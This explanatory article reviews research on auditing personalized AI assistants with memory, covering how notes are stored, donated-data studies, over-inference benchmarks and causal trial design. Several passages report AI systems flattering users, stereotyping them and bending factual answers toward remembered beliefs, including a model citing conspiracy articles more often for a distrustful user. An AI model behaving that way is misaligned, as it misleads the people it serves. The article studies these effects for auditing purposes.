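# Auditing how personalized AI assistants influence a population

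## How an assistant comes to differ from one user to the next

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot whose answers depend partly on who is asking. The best-known ones, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, keep information about their users and draw on it in later conversations. Auditing their influence means measuring how their answers vary across a population, and whether the variation changes what people believe or do. Researchers have spent about a decade auditing social media feeds for similar effects. Auditing assistants is a new problem because a model writes each answer new, for one person, in a conversation that outsiders do not see.

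Personalization here means any change in an assistant's answers that comes from information about the particular user. One source is memory, which consists of stored facts, summaries or past conversations that the assistant uses in later answers to the same person. Influence means a change that the assistant causes in a user's beliefs or habits, whether good or bad.

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a redesigned memory for ChatGPT, shows two answers to a question about what to buy to use TTL, a form of automatic flash control, with an underwater camera. When ChatGPT has no notes on the user, it gives a general checklist, and the user has to work out which parts fit together. When the user has talked about the camera in earlier chats, ChatGPT names that person's camera, housing and two flash units, recommends one trigger by its product code, and warns that probably no single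 trigger will work with both flashes. The second answer is plainly more useful, but ChatGPT uses the same memory to answer questions about vaccines or elections, where a tailored answer is much less obviously better.

### How a remark ends up in a later answer

The language model behind an assistant retains nothing between conversations. Each time a user sends a message, the product assembles a text, and the model replies to it. Two people who ask the same model the same question get different answers mainly because the product has assembled different texts for them. The answers can also differ by chance, because a model can respond to the same text in different ways.

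An assistant starts to differ from one user to the next when it records information about them. When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation, and mostly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. A year later the company added a background process called dreaming, which reviews many past chats and saves what seems worth keeping, including things the user mentioned only in passing. The 2026 redesign is based on that process. Claude, by contrast, has moved from summarizing chats after they end to saving notes during them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Gemini refers back to the chats in a user's activity log and generates "personalised insights" from them, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

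Products store this material differently. ChatGPT's older system keeps a list of separate items, while its newer one keeps a running summary. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, explains how users can switch between the two where their account allows it. Claude keeps a short file for each topic, which the user can open and edit. Stored notes can also change without any action by the user. In OpenAI's example, the system records a planned visit to Singapore in July and later rewrites it as a visit that took place in July 2026. An auditor who compares one account's answers in June and September may therefore be comparing answers based on different notes, even if the user said nothing in between.

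The product then has to select which notes are relevant to each question. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context seems likely to improve the answer. On paid plans, Claude can search old chats through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and copies them into the text the model reads before answering. The same person may therefore get a tailored answer to one question and a generic answer to the next, and an audit that asks only a few questions could easily miss the personalization.

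Finally, the selected notes go into the assembled text, next to the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the new question. The notes can also affect the answer indirectly, through web search. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to write a better search query. Two users' models may then read different web pages before they answer, and the difference in their answers will seem to come from the evidence rather than from the notes.

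ChatGPT sometimes shows users sources that contributed to a reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory, and its settings include a memory summary. OpenAI warns that the source list may not show every factor and that the summary leaves things out, so neither gives an auditor a full record of what the model read.

### What stays when memory is off

Much of the information that distinguishes one user from another comes from outside memory, which matters to anyone who wants a neutral answer for comparison. Users can type custom instructions into the settings, for instance about tone or their line of work. Linked apps let the assistant read mail, files or photos, and the device or account provides the user's location and name. Every conversation also starts with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the company writes for its product. The system prompt is not personalization if everybody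 gets the same one, but it is one reason a product can answer differently from the underlying model.

| What the model may read | Where it comes from | After the user turns memory off |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company | Stays |
| Custom instructions | The user | Gemini keeps them until the user deletes them; ChatGPT treats them as separate from memory |
| Past chats | The user's history | The chats stay on file; Claude's search through them has its own switch |
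| Linked apps | The user connects them | The connection lasts until the user ends it |
| Location | Internet address, device or account | Gemini always collects it |
| Account name | The user's account | ChatGPT can use it only while the chat-history setting is on |

OpenAI adds one more item: in rare, high-risk situations ChatGPT may still use earlier context for safety purposes, whatever the user has chosen.

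Turning memory off is therefore a poor way to get an unpersonalized answer, but each company offers something closer. In ChatGPT, a user can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized", which turns off memories, custom instructions and plugins. In Claude, a user can switch memory off for a single chat before the first message, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that such a chat neither reads memory nor searches past conversations. Gemini has a switch for Personal Intelligence, the feature that draws on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube history. Google says that turning it off for one chat also stops Gemini from using past chats and custom instructions, and that a button labelled "Try without personalization" regenerates a reply. That button is close to a ready-made audit tool because it keeps the question and the account fixed, though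 Gemini still has the user's approximate location.

The effect of deleting a chat varies by product. Gemini stops using the deleted chat for personalization. Claude keeps notes from a deleted chat until the user removes them individually or resets memory, and ChatGPT can also keep a separately saved memory after its chat is deleted. A researcher who deletes an account's chat history between tests may unknowingly leave some of this information in place.

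### Who has memory, and what it may hold

Memory in Claude is on by default for individual plans, including free ones. It also starts on for members of most company organizations created on or after October 31, 2026, while in older organizations each member has to turn it on. Google's published rules are a less reliable guide to who has a feature. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reported on November 10 that a page where users can read and correct Gemini's notes was officially open only to adults in the United States with a paid plan. The same article described the page working on a free account outside the country, in a browser but not in the mobile app. An auditor therefore cannot assume that two accounts run the same version of a product, or rely on the company's eligibility list alone to determine which features an account has.

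The companies also differ in how they handle sensitive subjects, which are the most likely to matter for beliefs. By default, Claude does not save notes on health, religion, politics and similar topics. Users can opt in, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves such a note. Google tells users that Gemini may draw on sensitive information from their chats when Memory is on, and OpenAI tells them that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it. According to these descriptions, a person's politics can carry over into a later answer in Gemini or ChatGPT with no further step, but in Claude only after the user agrees. However, Anthropic lists no comparable exclusion for chat search, so Claude could still retrieve an old conversation about an election when a paying user asks for it.

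The best evidence of what the notes contain in practice comes from users who shared their own data. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who used their legal right to a copy of their personal data and donated the files. ChatGPT records each note in those files as a call to an internal tool, so the researchers could trace every note to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

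By searching for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", the researchers detected user requests for only 84 of these notes, or 4%. This search would have missed requests worded differently, but it would have to have missed a great many to change the finding that ChatGPT created most notes unasked. A language model sorted the notes by content, marking 28% as containing personal data as defined in European law and 7% as containing the specially protected kinds, most often health data. More than half of the participants had at least one note of the protected kind, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unasked. These shares are approximate because the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 notes.

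The model also marked 52% of the notes as holding psychological information. One recorded that a user feared failure, particularly over big career decisions. But the category includes preferences, goals and plans as well as fears and beliefs, and many of these notes are probably no more intimate than what a colleague would learn in casual conversation. The ordinary notes still matter for an audit of influence, because knowing someone's goals and values would help a writer persuade them.

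*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analyzed 179,057 donated conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It searched in four languages for requests to save a note, allowed for misspellings, and still found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of the notes unasked. This suggests that the first study's result was not due to its small sample. About a fifth of the conversations contained personal health information, and the notes tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnoses. If so, someone who once asked about a bad week of sleep could keep getting answers written for an insomniac.

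Both studies examined the discrete notes kept by ChatGPT's older memory system, and the second collected its data in February 2026, before the redesign. Neither measured the running summary that the newer system relies on. Since the newer system needs no cue from the user, the share of stored material that users asked it to keep is unlikely to have risen.

Zaman and Hoque, drawing on earlier research, write that most users assume what they disclose stays inside the chat where they typed it. In the donated files that Dash and colleagues studied, 25 of the 80 participants had asked ChatGPT at least once to remember or forget something, so close to a third presumably knew that it could. This is a rough minimum, because others may have known and never asked. All 80 were regular users with at least 100 conversations, and awareness is probably lower among casual users.

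### Traits that nobody mentioned

An assistant's answers can rest on guesswork even when its notes about the user are accurate. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the notes they studied to be directly grounded in what the user had said. The guesswork starts when a task calls for more than the few facts a model has about someone, and researchers have measured this with a benchmark.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Testers give the same set to several models and compare the scores. Because every model gets the same input, differences in scores reflect the models rather than differences in what they were asked. But benchmarks are less realistic than ordinary use. Testers usually reach the model through its API, the interface for programmers, with no account or history attached, so answers in real accounts can differ from those a benchmark records.

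Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, built a benchmark from 150 invented people. They gave each of 12 models three facts about a person, typically a job and a hobby or two, and set six tasks, among them choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's apartment. Another model then sorted every claim about the person into one of four classes: grounded in the facts, a reasonable single step beyond them, a stereotype, or a fabrication. The score is the share of claims in the last two classes:

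over-inference rate = (stereotyped claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims

Across 143,616 claims, the rate ranged from 35% for the best model to 49% for the worst. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the machine's labels, and the two agreed 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable.

The test itself causes some of this invention, because nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without making things up. The rate was 59% on the more imaginative tasks and 27% on concrete ones such as the gift. The benchmark also tests models, not the notes that real products store. Still, 27% is high for a task as ordinary as choosing a present. In every model tested, the rate was also higher for people who fit a common stereotype (45%) than for people who defied one (37%). If assistants behave the same way in use, some of the difference between the answers two users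 get will depend on the groups they seem to belong to, and a list of stored notes won't show it.

### From different answers to changed minds

An assistant can give users different answers without influencing them. To test whether memory influences users, researchers can randomly assign who gets it. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, politics, habits and everything else, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Any later gap between them comes either from memory or from chance, and statistical tests show how large a gap chance alone could plausibly produce. Comparing people who keep memory on with people who turn it off cannot isolate the effect of memory, because the two groups probably differed from the start. Those who turn it off may care more about privacy or know more about software, and they may already have held different opinions. Anthropic's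 cut-off date for company teams slightly resembles random assignment, but organizations founded after October 2026 differ from older ones in many other ways.

Trials commonly measure such a gap in standard deviations. The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores scatter around their average. Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall between 30 and 70. If the group with memory then averages 52 and the group without it averages 50, the effect is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 standard deviations. Using this unit lets researchers compare a result on a 100-point scale with one on a seven-point scale. An effect of 0.5 would move a person from the middle of the population to above 69% of it, while an effect of 0.1 would move them above only 54%. The smaller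 shift would be hard to notice in one person, but if it applied to everyone on an evenly split question, it would carry about 4% of the population across the midpoint.

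## What an audit of influence has to estimate

An assistant's memory can change a person's habits only if the stored notes change an answer, the answer changes a belief, and the belief changes behaviour. An audit has to measure each step separately, because results at one step have so far been poor predictors of results at the next.

### From memory to answer to belief to habit

Bogen argues in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that the usual benchmarks miss risks that arise only when a model is combined with the information it has accumulated about a person. To measure the effect of that information, a tester has to change it and keep everything else the same.

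*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) measured the effect of a memory about the user on six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The models used a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Each run with a short memory, such as "The user identifies as a Republican," was paired with a run that had no memory but used the same model, question and article order. A placebo memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

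A memory that the user likes a certain publisher raised the share of answers citing that publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A memory that the user is a Republican moved the first three citations to the right by 0.125 on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning publishers) to +1 (all right-leaning), which is equivalent to swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. A memory that the user is a Democrat moved them 0.035 to the left, which could have been chance.

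Measuring the slant of an assistant's answers does not show whether readers changed their minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often a Google model used manipulative tactics and how far 10,101 participants changed their beliefs and choices. The frequency of the tactics did not reliably predict the change. Slant is different from manipulation, but this result is a good reason not to use the number of slanted answers to estimate how many readers changed their minds.

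The step from belief to behaviour is just as uncertain. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for real petitions with 14,779 British adults, then recorded their attitudes and whether they signed. The correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second experiment. With so few data points, the study could have missed a moderately strong correlation. But supplying information, which was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, was the worst for getting signatures. Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already did. An audit that measured only opinions would have missed many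 of the people whose behaviour changed.

An audit also has to estimate how much of an effect lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate effect on attitudes remained a month later. At that rate, an audit that surveys people only at the end of a chat would find an effect more than twice as large as the one that remains after a month.

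### The same chain in symbols

Call the question *q* and the memory stored about user *i* *m<sub>i</sub>*. Since answers also vary by chance, memory changes the probabilities of many possible answers:

P(answer | q, m<sub>i</sub>)

Auditors can score each answer for slant, *s*, which is how far it favours one side of a contested question on a fixed scale. The shift in slant for user *i* is then

shift<sub>i</sub>(q) = E[s | q, m<sub>i</sub>] − E[s | q, no memory]

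where E stands for the expected value, the average over a very large number of repeated answers. If positive scores favour Republicans, reversing the sign for Democratic users turns this into a measure of slant toward the user's own party.

Audits can collect only a limited number of answers. Suppose the slant of repeated answers to one question has a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten answers from each condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/10), or about 0.22, so an apparent shift of 0.2 could easily be chance. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 takes 200 answers per condition, for one user and one question. Auditors can pool many users to estimate an average shift, as Hagar pooled questions and models. Pooling doesn't help them measure how much the shift varies between users, because variation between repeated answers makes users look different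 even when memory has no effect. With ten answers per condition, the measured shifts would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 across users even if every true shift were zero. Auditors have to estimate that noise, for instance from several accounts with identical notes, and subtract its variance from the variance of the measured shifts.

The effect on the user's belief is

effect<sub>i</sub> = Y<sub>i</sub>(on) − Y<sub>i</sub>(off)

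Here Y<sub>i</sub>(on) is the opinion user *i* would hold at the end of a study with memory on, and Y<sub>i</sub>(off) is the opinion the same user would hold with memory off. Statisticians call these two values potential outcomes. *Y* can also stand for a habit, such as how many days a week someone reads a newspaper.

### Why nobody can see the effect on one user

Each user goes through the study either with memory or without it, so one of the two potential outcomes is always missing. Turning memory on for a month and then off for a month doesn't reveal the missing outcome, because opinions from the first month can persist into the second. The user's history isn't enough to infer it either, because the system has already shaped that history. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that a method for predicting the future preferences of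 a recommendation feed's users can't readily work out what those preferences would have been under a different system from the start.

Random assignment gets around the problem for averages, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages:

average effect = E[Y(on) − Y(off)] = E[Y(on)] − E[Y(off)]

Researchers can estimate the first average on the right from the users with memory on, and the second from the users with memory off. They can do the same within any subgroup, such as Republicans or people over 60, if they define it by something they recorded before the trial.

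*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) lists the assumptions needed to estimate a causal effect. Each condition must mean one well-defined thing, and one user's outcome must not depend on which conditions other users get. Assignment must be independent of the potential outcomes, and every condition must have some chance of being assigned. Random assignment satisfies the last two assumptions. The first can still fail if a company redesigns its memory system halfway through the trial, and the second can fail if users share what the assistant told them with other users.

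A trial that randomizes memory also can't isolate the effect of a particular kind of answer. Fresh and Shin imagine a therapist and an internet troll, both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and has a fairly civil conversation, while the troll insults it and things escalate. Their conversations differ for reasons that probably also affect their opinions. Likewise, users whose memory produces strongly slanted answers differ from users whose memory does not, so comparing the two groups would bring back the differences that random assignment removed. The trial estimates the effect of turning memory on, so researchers would have to randomize the slant itself to isolate its effect.

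### What a trial cannot recover

Even a perfect trial leaves the distribution of individual effects largely unknown. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website where half of the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The data would look the same whether the change affected nobody or turned every clicker into a non-clicker and vice versa.

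Suppose the outcome is whether a user holds a correct belief about a vaccine. Let *p<sub>off</sub>* and *p<sub>on</sub>* be the shares who hold it with memory off and on. The share of users harmed, meaning those who would be right without memory and wrong with it, must lie between

max(0, p<sub>off</sub> − p<sub>on</sub>) and min(p<sub>off</sub>, 1 − p<sub>on</sub>)

If both shares are 50%, memory could be harming anywhere from none of the users to half of them. Recruiting more people won't narrow that range, but a good questionnaire before the trial can. Suppose the answers divide users into two equal groups, and 90% of one group and 10% of the other hold the correct belief, whether memory is on or off. Applying the formula within each group lowers the upper limit from 50% to 10%.

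*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) derives the tightest possible limits for outcomes on a continuous scale, but these limits can be wide in practice. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates how many borrowers would save money if lenders required a fixed repayment schedule. Without extra assumptions, it finds only that at least 28% would. The figure rises to around 90% under rank invariance, the assumption that each borrower has the same cost rank under both systems.

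That assumption is hard to defend for political opinions. If an assistant's memory pushes Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right, a conservative Democrat and a liberal Republican with similar views can swap places on the left-right scale. Auditors who report the share of users an assistant has influenced should therefore give a range or state the assumption behind a single number.

### Two groups that move apart

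Even without these difficulties, the average effect can be zero while groups in the population move further apart. Suppose a population has two equal groups with mean opinions of −1 and +1 and a variance of 1 inside each group. The total variance is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their means, or 1 + 1² = 2.00. Now suppose personalization moves each group 0.1 outward, to −1.1 and +1.1. The average effect is (−0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0, but the gap between the groups grows from 2.0 to 2.2, and the total variance rises to 1 + 1.1² = 2.21.

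If memory polarizes a population by pushing users in opposite directions, the effects can cancel out, and a trial that reported only the average would show no effect. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found opposite effects of this kind in what the social network X recommends to different kinds of user.

The total variance isn't enough by itself either:

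| What memory does | Average effect | Gap between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Moves everyone up by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| Moves each group 0.1 outward | 0 | 2.2 | 2.21 |
| Moves each group 0.1 inward | 0 | 1.8 | 1.81 |
| Moves each person a tenth further from their own group's mean | 0 | 2.0 | 2.21 |

The third and fifth rows have the same average and variance, but the two groups move apart only in the third. In the fifth, opinions become more divided within each group. That could happen if memory amplified some trait the auditors had not recorded, and the subgroup averages would not show this division. An audit therefore has to report the average effect, the effects in subgroups chosen in advance, and the spread of opinions with memory on and off.

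Random assignment recovers this spread, because each variance describes people under a single condition. It only puts bounds on the spread of the individual effects. In the outward case, opinions have a standard deviation of 1.41 with memory off and 1.49 with it on. Those two figures imply only that the standard deviation of the effects is between 0.07 and 2.90. The true value in the example is 0.1.

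### Compared with what

All of these quantities are differences, so they depend on the baseline. I have used the assistant with memory off as the baseline so far, but an audit could reasonably choose another.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same assistant with memory off | What does memory add? |
| No assistant | Does using the assistant change people at all? |
| A search engine | Does it change people more than the tool they might otherwise use? |
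| Last year's version | Has the product's influence changed? |

Comparing an assistant with memory on and off is the natural way to judge a memory feature, and the easiest test for a company to run. But the comparison cancels out any effect the assistant has on all its users, with or without memory. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot kept nothing between sessions, another's remembered earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a survey. Whichever version people used, their views of how competent and useful the chatbot was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly through repeated use. A comparison of memory on and off would largely miss these changes, even though the assistant caused them.

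Whether an assistant is compared with no help or with a search engine can change an audit's conclusion. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help, then tested what they knew about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than Google users. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, likewise found nearly identical changes in belief among British participants who researched political issues with a chatbot and those who used a search engine. These results suggest that chatbots inform people who would otherwise have had no help, but make little difference to people who would have searched instead. Both findings are averages and could hide opposite effects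 in subgroups.

Comparing the assistant with last year's version would show whether an update had changed its influence. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how such a comparison can fail. A 2025 update to the model GPT-4o made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Before the launch, OpenAI's evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. The old version was a suitable baseline, but the tests measured whether people liked the new model, which is a bad way to detect flattery. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that it does so broadly.

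Outsiders usually can't run a test like that once a company retires the old version. They can compare today's answers with answers they saved a year ago, but the news and the users' notes will have changed as well.

A baseline is not necessarily neutral. Without any memory, all six models in Hagar's experiment cited more left-leaning than right-leaning publishers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol started furthest to the left, at −0.36, and the Republican memory moved it 0.24 to the right. This brought its citations closer to an even balance of publishers, which does not guarantee accuracy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far a system may move a person's preferences away from a reference path, and acknowledges that the right reference depends on culture and on the person's stage of development. A regulator who wanted such a limit would first have to choose the reference, and that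 choice is partly political.

### Adapting the manner and adapting the content

Many differences between the answers users get are harmless or welcome. A ten-year-old and an engineer, for example, should get different explanations of how a bridge stays up. The serious problem is answers whose factual content changes to suit what the user already believes.

Researchers draw this distinction slightly differently. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) separates matching an AI's communication style to a user's personality from fitting the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the user's demographics and values. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguish affective alignment, such as empathy and emotional validation, from epistemic alignment, such as adopting the user's beliefs. They think personalization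 should ideally affect only affective alignment.

In one study, researchers gave nine models randomly generated user profiles and had another model compare the answers with answers written without a profile. The profiles generally made the models more validating. With profiles, the models were also more willing to question how the user had framed a problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. An audit therefore needs to score manner and content separately, because a warmer answer is not necessarily more compliant.

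*PersistBench* (2026) defines the clearest kind of failure, memory-induced sycophancy, as a model bending an answer that should be neutral and factual toward beliefs or attributes stored in memory. Hagar's experiment contains a likely example. One memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. With that memory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false claim or conspiracy theory in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without the memory. Citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it. OpenAI's three models never cited these articles.

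It also matters whether the user stated the belief. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes shifting toward an opinion the user has stated from shifting toward one the model infers from the user's identity. Shifting toward an inferred opinion seems worse to me because the model has to rely on a stereotype. A Republican who supports abortion rights, for example, could get answers slanted toward a view they don't hold.

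Emphasis is harder to classify. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes two sets of sample instructions for personalizing answers. One lets the model personalize the framing or examples of a factual answer even if the core answer is the same for everyone, and the other tells it to tailor "examples, emphasis, and framing" even for factual questions. If an assistant opens with a drug's side effects for a nervous user and with its benefits for an enthusiastic one, the two could come away with different beliefs about the drug even if every sentence was true. Auditors therefore have to score what an answer includes, omits and puts first, as well as whether its statements are correct.

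Still, there is a good case for tailoring some content. A pregnant woman who asks about a painkiller needs different facts from a man with a bad knee. Tailoring to beliefs can also help, since people who doubt something for a particular reason are more likely to benefit from an answer that addresses that reason. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites earlier research in which personalized dialogues with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. Users also sometimes ask for tailoring, such as when they tell an assistant to favour a newspaper they trust.

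A system that can find the argument most likely to move someone toward the truth can probably also find the one most likely to move them away from it. There is usually a well-supported answer to a conspiracy theory, but often not to a question about immigration or abortion, so on those questions the company that builds the assistant would in effect choose which way to move people. Preferring one newspaper is also not the same as asking the assistant to put it first in an answer about election fraud. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) suggests letting users set how far an AI adapts to their views and giving them access to non-personalized alternatives. These measures would help only if users realize that an answer has been tailored.

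I think the most workable test is to keep a user's circumstances fixed and change only the belief the assistant remembers. An auditor could ask about a vaccine from two accounts with the same age, health and location, one noting that the user trusts vaccines and the other that the user fears them. If the answers address different worries but describe the same risks, the assistant has adapted in a way that is easy to defend. If the stated risk changes, or one answer omits the evidence against one side, the assistant has adapted the facts to the user.

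## Audits through real users' accounts

Test accounts that an auditor sets up to differ in one stored belief lack the months of conversation behind the assistant's notes about a real user, so an auditor can instead have real users ask the questions. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the prompts through the API to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any information about a user.

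Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or college majors. When the prompt asked which companies the user might like, 93% of the API answers included Tesla and 91% included Patagonia, compared with 35% and 37% of the answers from users' accounts. The researchers measured variety by the number of different options across 100 answers, how often the five most popular options came up, and entropy, which runs from 1.61 if every answer lists the same five options to 6.21 if no option repeats. Answers from users' accounts were more varied than the API answers on all nine questions and all three measures, though one type of simulated user tended to produce even more variety.

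The other four prompts were benchmark questions with set answers. On one medical question, the answers across accounts covered all four options. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this doesn't show how often personalization causes mistakes in general.

Both models are now old, and the study came before the 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory. The accounts may also have been more personalized than usual, because the researchers asked participants to make sure memory was on and invited them to fill in their custom instructions.

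### Memory or the product around it

The drop from 93% to 35% is far too large to be chance, but memory is only one possible cause. The accounts also had a system prompt, a location and often a name, which the API calls lacked. Restaurant suggestions would vary across the country even if the assistant had only its users' locations. To isolate the effect of memory, the study would have needed a second set of answers from the same accounts with memory off. If 35% of those answers had also named Tesla, memory would explain none of the drop.

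Later studies show that the product alone can change answers substantially. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran nine benchmarks on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using new accounts with memory and chat history switched off. They submitted each prompt to the chat interface and the API within seconds of each other. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and its answers were slightly more consistent across runs.

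Some gaps are much larger than that average. One test gives a model a personal dispute, then a version with the rights and wrongs reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on this test through the API than through the app, so an audit using only the API would have missed much of the app's sycophancy.

The gap barely shrank when the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the companies' system prompts to their API requests. Its average size, ignoring direction, fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. System prompts could still explain more of the gap, because the circulated versions may have been incomplete or out of date. Part of the gap could also come from the models themselves, since the companies don't confirm that the app and the API run exactly the same model.

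Auditors can't correct API results by a fixed amount. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience with two OpenAI models. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much sycophancy, escalation and similar behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT's temporary chats. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller, and the temporary chats showed more of this behaviour than the API. One API model also reversed its behaviour between two tests run two months apart.

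For open questions with web search, the most useful comparison comes from an audit of shopping advice. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, took 117 product questions that real users had written and put each one three times to ChatGPT and Gemini. They used logged-out sessions, so memory played no part, and sent the same question to the API a fraction of a second after each answer arrived. They then compared the websites shown as sources:

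overlap = websites in both answers ÷ websites in either answer

Two answers that each cite three websites and have one in common therefore overlap by 1 ÷ 5, or 20%.

| Average overlap in cited websites | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| App and API, same question | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| App, same question asked twice | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| API, same question asked twice | 37.9% | 43.0% |

The API's sources overlapped with the ChatGPT app's by 12.0%, which should be compared with 26.0% rather than 100%, because the app's own sources overlapped by only 26.0% when it was asked again. By that standard the API was still a poor match, with about half the overlap the app had with itself. As in the benchmark study, the models behind the app and the API may have differed.

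These results make the API a poor baseline for measuring the effect of memory, so auditors need to compare answers with memory on and off within the same product. They also need to ask every question more than once, because the results show that answers vary a lot when the same question is repeated.

### The Princeton election audit

Researchers at Princeton University did both just before the 2026 US midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives their first results, from 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, the participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting plans, which the researchers did not pass on to ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions to ChatGPT through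 their accounts and recorded the replies.

Political scientists on the project chose questions about Senate candidates' positions on particular issues, the administration's record (such as the effects of tariffs), and local election news. They also included requests for voting advice for someone who cared most about a particular issue, such as the cost of living. The extension sent each question four times per user, twice with memory on and twice with memory off.

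Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, scored every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They scored a user's four answers to a question together, in shuffled order and without labels showing which had used memory.

#### Subtracting repeat variation

Suppose one user's answers to a question get these scores:

- memory on: +1.0 and +0.5
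- memory off: 0.0 and −0.5

An auditor who collected only one answer from each setting might have got the first and the last, and reported a difference of 1.5 points. Comparing each memory-on answer with each memory-off answer gives four gaps of 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which average 1.0. But two answers from the same setting also differ by 0.5, and memory can't be the reason. The excess difference is what remains:

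excess = average gap between settings − average gap within a setting = 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5

If memory had no effect, all four answers would vary in the same way, so the two kinds of gap would be equal on average over many users, and the excess would be zero.

In the Princeton audit, the excess was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. If memory had no effect, an excess this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such audits.

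The excess is usually smaller than the shift that causes it, because a modest shift widens the gap between some pairs of noisy answers and narrows it between others. The excess is also an average, so very different patterns can produce the same value. Suppose repeated answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An excess of 0.1 points could mean that memory moves every answer by about 0.4 points, or that it moves one answer in 20 by 2.5 points and leaves the rest unchanged. The second pattern would worry a regulator more, since a few users would get very different advice.

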